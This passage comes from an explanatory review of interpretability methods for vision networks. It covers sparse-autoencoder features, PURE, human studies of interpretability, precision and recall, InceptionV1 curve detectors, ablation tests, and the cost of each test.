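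Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without trying to show how typical they are. Two other points matter for anyone repeating the work. The copy of the network in Lucent, a popular visualisation library, had small errors in a normalisation layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour, so images made with that copy may reflect a slightly different network. Gorton also first trained autoencoders on only one of the parallel branches in each of the two deepest layers studied, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. A later autoencoder trained on all the branches of one of these layers found many features spread across several. Even the feature most concentrated on the original branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies this further but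 leaves an overall account of the network to future work.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

PURE, the 2024 method by Dreyer and colleagues, keeps the original unit but splits its activations into groups. For each of the 100 images that activate the unit most, it calculates how much each channel in the layer below contributed to the activation, much as Hesse and colleagues do. K-means clustering then sorts these lists of contributions into groups, usually two. Each group becomes a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the group whose average list is closest to its own. For instance, one unit splits into "hairy dog" and "maze".

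An earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues clustered the activations of the unit's own layer, which reflect everything in the photograph, relevant or not. For a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, these activations differ between photographs of boats and aeroplanes, while the contributions PURE uses stay mostly the same. Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods by cropping each image to the relevant part and measuring distances between the crops with CLIP. PURE produced tighter and better separated groups than clustering by activations, and did nearly as well as grouping the crops by appearance with DINOv2.

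No people took part in that test, and the "feature visualizations" in the paper are cropped photographs, not synthetic images. PURE also assigns each image to only one pattern, even when both are present, whereas a sparse autoencoder could report both. For the earlier sum unit, an image with both patterns gives the contributions (3, 2). These are closer to the contributions for a alone, (3, 0), than to those for b alone, (0, 2), so PURE would assign the image to a even though b supplies two fifths of the response.

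### Neurons from patients with Parkinson's disease

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, applied the approach to a convolutional network they had trained on more than 100,000 images of brain cells. They grew the cells from the stem cells of healthy people and of people with three inherited forms of Parkinson's disease, and stained the nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes. A simple classifier using the network's activations told the four groups apart with 90.3% accuracy.

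They then trained sparse autoencoders on a late layer with 512 channels. These were gated autoencoders, a variant that decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The table shows the effect of the penalty on a dictionary of 4,096 features. (The paper lists the middle setting twice, with slightly different accuracies.)

| λ | Average number of active features | Variance left unexplained | Accuracy |
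|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5–89.9% |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

In the examples shown, ordinary channels responded to mitochondria and lysosomes together, while sparse features responded to single structures such as the nuclear envelope. Activation maximisation on the sparse features produced images that Park and colleagues interpreted as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus.

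The researchers used the strongest penalty for these interpretations, so the readable features account for only 28% of the variance in the layer. Accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the missing variance matters little for telling the four groups apart. It could still matter for other things the layer encodes, such as how many cells are dying, which the researchers could partly predict from the original activations. They also report that more autoencoder features than network channels are specific to one disease group. But the autoencoder has eight times as many features as the network has channels, so it would probably have more of these anyway, and comparing proportions would be more informative. The researchers did not test whether biologists who don't know the hypothesis would interpret the images the same way.

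### Whether people understand sparse features better

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. It reports psychophysical experiments on single neurons and on features from dictionary methods, including sparse autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation. The paper's first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), concludes that sparse combinations of neurons are a better basis for interpretation than single neurons and that they contribute more to the network's decisions.

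Some of the same researchers questioned the usual way of testing this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the choice between two photographs with units from the nine-network study, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. These reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, yet people scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing. Presumably the weakly activating references let them rule out one of the photographs. The original scores of 83% and 80% are 23 and about 26 points above these new scores, which puts the vision transformer ahead of the ResNet-50 instead of behind it.

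The new study avoids the problem by removing the choice. It covers sparse features from the last layer of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it responds in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

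| Network | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could locate most features well above chance, but clearly less well in the four general-purpose networks than in the similarly sized ViT-B trained on labels. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both location and agreement. The study doesn't compare sparse features with neurons. It also can't isolate what the synthetic image contributed, because every participant saw photographs and heatmaps beside it.

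In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose a concept for a feature, based on captions for patches of five images and the feature's activation on each patch. The model then used that concept to predict the feature's activations on ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. They scored interpretability as the correlation between predicted and real activations. Across 27 combinations of transformer, dataset and type of autoencoder, the reconstructions explained 89–99% of the variance, but the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with each other.

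A low score could also result from the captions, which describe a coarse grid of patches and leave out much of what is visible. In a small survey with two features, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with people's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This interval is too wide to establish how well the model can replace human raters.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse features from CLIP and DINOv2 representations with concepts that people had labelled, and checked the matches by altering specific attributes. It found that making the dictionary of features larger can weaken the match, so adding features until every pattern has its own is not a safe strategy.

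Most of the 2026 evidence concerns transformers. For convolutional networks, the comparison by Zhou and colleagues favours sparse features but relies on one AI rater. In the experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues, by contrast, sparse features made the images less likely to reproduce the network's original prediction.

### What can go wrong with the new units

A filter is part of the network, and the next layer receives its exact activation, whereas a sparse feature belongs to a second network that only approximates the first one's activations. If that approximation leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, even perfect images of every sparse feature would omit whatever is in that 40%.

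The features can also change when the autoencoder is retrained, even if the original network stays the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature has a similar counterpart when the autoencoder is trained again from a new random start. Many unstable features lay in subspaces that did reappear. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs capture the same part of the layer's activity, but the four directions could have four different images. The unstable features had little individual effect on the network, and pooling features from several runs gave a more stable dictionary. It is therefore worth checking that a sparse feature reappears after retraining before interpreting its image. Filters don't need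 this check when the network is fixed, because they are part of the network itself.

Finally, the image still comes from activation maximisation, with the same regularisers and bias towards extremes. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues apply to any function of an image, including a sparse feature. The autoencoder also adds a new source of error, because it learned its directions from photographs, while the search can produce activations that no photograph does. In the two-channel example, an encoder can detect wheels by computing ReLU(c1 + c2 − 1). If the search can push the first channel to 20 while the second stays at 0, the wheel feature responds at 19, and the picture would show intense fur.

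## Testing what an image suggests about a filter

If a filter's visualisation shows a dog's snout, researchers can hypothesise that the filter detects snouts and look for evidence against this. If the hypothesis is right, photographs with snouts should activate the filter more than photographs without them, and its response should fall gradually as a drawn snout becomes less snout-like. Its weights should combine channels for things like noses and fur, and removing the filter should make the network worse at recognising dogs. A filter may pass one of these tests and fail another.

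### Precision and recall

In this invented example, a researcher runs 1,000 photographs through a network and records whether the filter responds.

| | Filter responds | Filter doesn't respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No snout | 160 | 790 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of snout photographs that excite the filter, is 40/50, or 0.8. Precision, the share of exciting photographs that contain a snout, is 40/200, or 0.2. So the filter responds to most snout photographs, but four out of five photographs that excite it contain no snout.

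The strongest examples may not reveal this. If the 40 snouts produce activations of about 8 and the other 160 photographs about 2, the top 40 photographs will all show snouts, and the visualisation probably will too. Whether the weak responses matter depends on the next layer. A filter in that layer with a suitable negative bias could suppress them. If it simply adds up the activations, the snouts and the other photographs contribute equally over the whole set, because 40 × 8 and 160 × 2 are both 320.

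*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists studies that score a description of a neuron by recall and others that use precision, overlap or correlation. It also describes sampling only top-ranked and random images as biased. In the snout example, the top 20 photographs and 20 random ones would typically include about 24 that excite the filter, 21 of them with snouts, so the estimated precision would be about 87% instead of 20%.

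Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a real case in AlexNet, although the unit is in a fully connected layer. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 butterfly photographs, and 72 others produced no response. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, recall was high, but about 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit is not a butterfly detector.

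The 99% sounds worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. If a unit responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other photographs, about 85% of the photographs it responded to would not show a monarch. Precision is therefore easier to judge when compared with how often the concept appears overall. In the invented example, snouts appear in 5% of all photographs and in 20% of those that excite the filter.

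Gale and colleagues also showed people synthetic images for all 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, using 100 images from a generator for each filter. Five or six people judged whether a filter's images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the judges said yes for only 4.3% of the filters (about 11). For those filters, the judges mostly agreed on what the object was, but their answer matched the class of the photograph that most activated the filter only about a third of the time. That figure is rough because it comes from so few filters, and the task didn't count textures or shapes as an answer. Even so, it shows that people can agree on what an image depicts and still be wrong about the filter.

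### Photographs from the whole range of activations

To find out what a filter responds to weakly, one has to look at the photographs that cause its weaker responses. Gorton divided the range from zero to a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew photographs at random from each.

*LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* does something similar for filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50-based network trained to recognise bird species. It shows a grid of photographs with one column per filter, and the columns are ordered by the filters' maximum activation. Within each column, the photographs run from the strongest activation at the top to the weakest at the bottom. Photographs with stronger activations more often contained the filter's pattern, while many filters with a low maximum activation seemed to respond to random features. The study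 therefore uses only the filters with the highest activations for each photograph.

The evidence for this is the grid, since the study includes no count of how often each pattern appears. The order of the filters also depends on the scale of their outputs, as in any ranking by raw activation.

The spacing of the samples also matters. If a filter responds to one photograph in ten, ten examples spaced evenly by rank will include only about one response. Spacing them evenly by activation will include many more, but it makes strong responses look more common than they are. In the snout example, taking equal numbers of photographs from the strong and weak groups would give an estimated precision of 50%. Weighting each group by its true size corrects the estimate to 20%.

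### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports unusually thorough tests of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. The visualisation of each unit showed a curve at a particular orientation, with contrasting colours on its two sides and fine lines at right angles to it. Visualisations made with an added diversity term still showed only curves. The researchers hypothesised that the units respond to curves themselves, to many kinds of curve and to little else, and that together they cover every orientation.

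They began with photographs for one unit, number 379, and included its negative values before the ReLU.

| Value before the ReLU | What the photographs typically showed |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no curve, or curves turned by about 45° |
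| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45° |

Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the unit, then made images of the combination. These images showed curves.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the unit's activations. The labels matched the activations well, but strong activations were so rare that most photographs labelled as curves would have activated the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers didn't report precision and recall because a few labelling errors would have dominated the result. For example, if 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a clear curve and the unit responds strongly to 90 of them,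 its recall is 90%. If the labeller mistakes 2% of the other 9,900 for curves, and the unit doesn't respond strongly to those, the measured recall falls to 30%.

The researchers weighted each level of activation by its strength as well as its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which became visible in images made from the weighted activations. This is plausible, but those images use the unit's own weights, which favour curves, so they might show a faint curve where there isn't one. Having a second person label the disputed photographs would have been a more independent check.

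#### How the response changed with orientation and curvature

A tuning curve is a graph of a unit's response as one property of the input changes. Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that excited one curve detector, rotated them in small steps and recorded the responses of the whole family of curve detectors. Each unit's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped responding, the next one started. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature.

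Drawings gave the researchers more control, because they could vary orientation and radius separately. The drawings that excited the unit most had roughly the same orientation and curvature as the visualisation, and produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average for photographs. The unit responded to a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. It responded to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to gentle ones, because a tighter curve contains lines in more directions.

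A unit that responds to any line in the right direction would also respond to many curves, so the researchers drew angles, which have two straight sides and a sharp corner. The unit responded most strongly when both sides lined up with its preferred curve and less strongly when only one did. Rounding off the corner increased the response further. The unit therefore prefers curves, although it also responds partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations.

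The drawings also showed, as the photographs hadn't, that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could alter the response by several standard deviations. A tuning curve measured in coarse steps could easily miss such jumps.

#### What the weights showed

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined how the curve detectors get their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When an earlier and a later detector have the same orientation, the large positive weights between them form a curve. The later detector adds up evidence for a short piece of curve running in the right direction at each point along it. The weights from earlier detectors of the opposite orientation are negative, which explains why curves facing the wrong way gave strongly negative values. Activation maximisation doesn't test for this inhibition.

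If the units are rotated copies of each other, their weights should rotate too. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows this for four detectors at 90° to each other, though the four were chosen for their clean weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter test, in which the researchers wrote the weights for artificial curve detectors by hand. The artificial detectors' responses to drawn curves approximated those of the real ones over a range of radii and orientations. The proposed mechanism is therefore enough to produce most of the behaviour on drawings, though the real units might do something extra on photographs.

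Interpreting weights depends on knowing what the earlier channels detect. *Zoom In* notes that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them can represent 25 possible connections. The weights shown in the paper are also slightly simplified, because they merge two convolutions and ignore the ReLU between them.

#### What the tests left unexplained

Nobody knows why the visualisations contain fine lines at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that many real curves have such lines, for example the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. The lines might also help the units to detect fur, increase the contrast around the curve, or be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. The same lines appear in networks trained on other photographs, so they are probably not a quirk of one search.

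The hypothesis that the family of curve detectors covers every orientation was only partly right. The tuning curves had gaps, which the researchers explain partly by other units that respond to two orientations at once. Gorton's sparse features later filled several of the gaps. *Zoom In* adds that many of the smaller weights have no known role, and that the tests can't rule out rare responses to something other than curves.

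A similar investigation in the next layer changed the interpretation of unit 406. The unit looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues say it is better described as detecting a tilted circle.

### Removing a filter

The tests so far concern what excites a filter. Removing the filter shows whether the rest of the network depends on it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set a filter's activation map to zero for every image and measured how much worse the network performed. Setting the map to the filter's average activation instead did more damage. This makes sense for a filter that rarely responds, because its activation is normally zero and using the average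 adds a weak response at every position in every image.

They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly the unit responds to its top class than to the others. Selectivity predicted importance poorly, and in one network the more selective units tended to matter less. The network therefore does not necessarily depend on a filter that has an obvious top class.

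Overall accuracy can hide a loss that affects only a few classes, though. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a filter that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average across all of them by only about 0.06 points.

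More than half the filters in that layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class. Some of this could be chance, because the largest of 365 changes will usually be above zero even if the filter does nothing special. But Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains in other classes, which suggests chance can't explain losses this large. In their examples, the classes with the largest losses also matched what the filter responded to. This supports the reading "bed", but a filter for pillows would probably cause losses in the same classes.

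If removing a filter does no damage, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose two filters each respond to snouts with an activation of 1, and the network outputs "dog" whenever their activations add up to at least 1.

| Filters left in the network | Sum for a photograph of a snout | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Dog |
| Either one | 1 | Dog |
| Neither | 0 | Not dog |

The network needs at least one of the two filters to recognise the dog, but removing either alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this kind of redundancy in real networks, where several units represent the same feature. Removing filters in groups can reveal the redundancy if one knows which filters to group.

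Damage from removing a filter shows only that this particular network relies on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that training had adjusted all the other units to work with the filter present. In the 2019 study, one further pass through the training data restored most of the lost accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training and reduced it by a factor of about 2.5 in a small ResNet without losing accuracy. A network may therefore depend on a selective filter even though it could have learned the task with less selective ones.

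### Which test to use, and what it costs

The first section separated four questions: whether repeated runs agree, whether the image covers everything the filter responds to, whether it describes the response to photographs, and whether it helps people predict that response. The table gives rough estimates of the work required for a layer of 512 filters, assuming 50,000 photographs and a computer that processes 1,000 per second. The numbers of searches, labels and weight patterns per filter are only illustrative.

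| Test | Question it helps to answer | Computing | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five searches per filter | Do repeated runs agree? | 6.6 million steps, at 2,560 per search | Little, if a program compares the images |
| 50 photographs per filter from the whole range | Does the image describe the response to photographs? Does it miss other patterns? | Under a minute | 25,600 labels |
| Drawings that vary one property | Which changes does the filter tolerate? This is part of coverage. | Seconds per set of drawings | Designing a set for each kind of filter |
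| The ten largest groups of weights per filter | Could the filter respond to patterns missing from the image? | Almost none | Interpreting 5,120 groups of weights |
| Removing each filter in turn | None of the four; it tests whether the network relies on the filter | About seven hours | Little |
| Choosing between two photographs | Can people predict the response? | Little | About 15,000 answers |

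The test in the last row would cost about $1,800, scaled down from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's estimate for the whole of GoogLeNet. Photographs take little compute to process because one pass records the responses of all 512 filters, but labelling them takes much longer. At five seconds per label, 50 photographs per filter would take about 36 hours, and 800 per filter, as in the curve study, would take about 570. Drawings take less work per filter when many filters belong to one family, as the curve detectors do, but it is hard to know what to draw for a filter that seems to detect fur or dog heads.

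Redundancy makes removal tests take much longer, because filters that share a feature have to be removed together. A layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs, and testing them all would take the same computer about 76 days. Testing every pair would still miss a feature that three filters share.

Repeating all of Cammarata and colleagues' work would be impractical for most layers. They expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. Even at one month for every ten filters, a layer of 512 filters would take more than four years. They also say that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, so they spent much of that time confirming and refining a reading that was right from the start. But the cup detector also looked like a curve detector at first, and it took photographs to tell the two apart.
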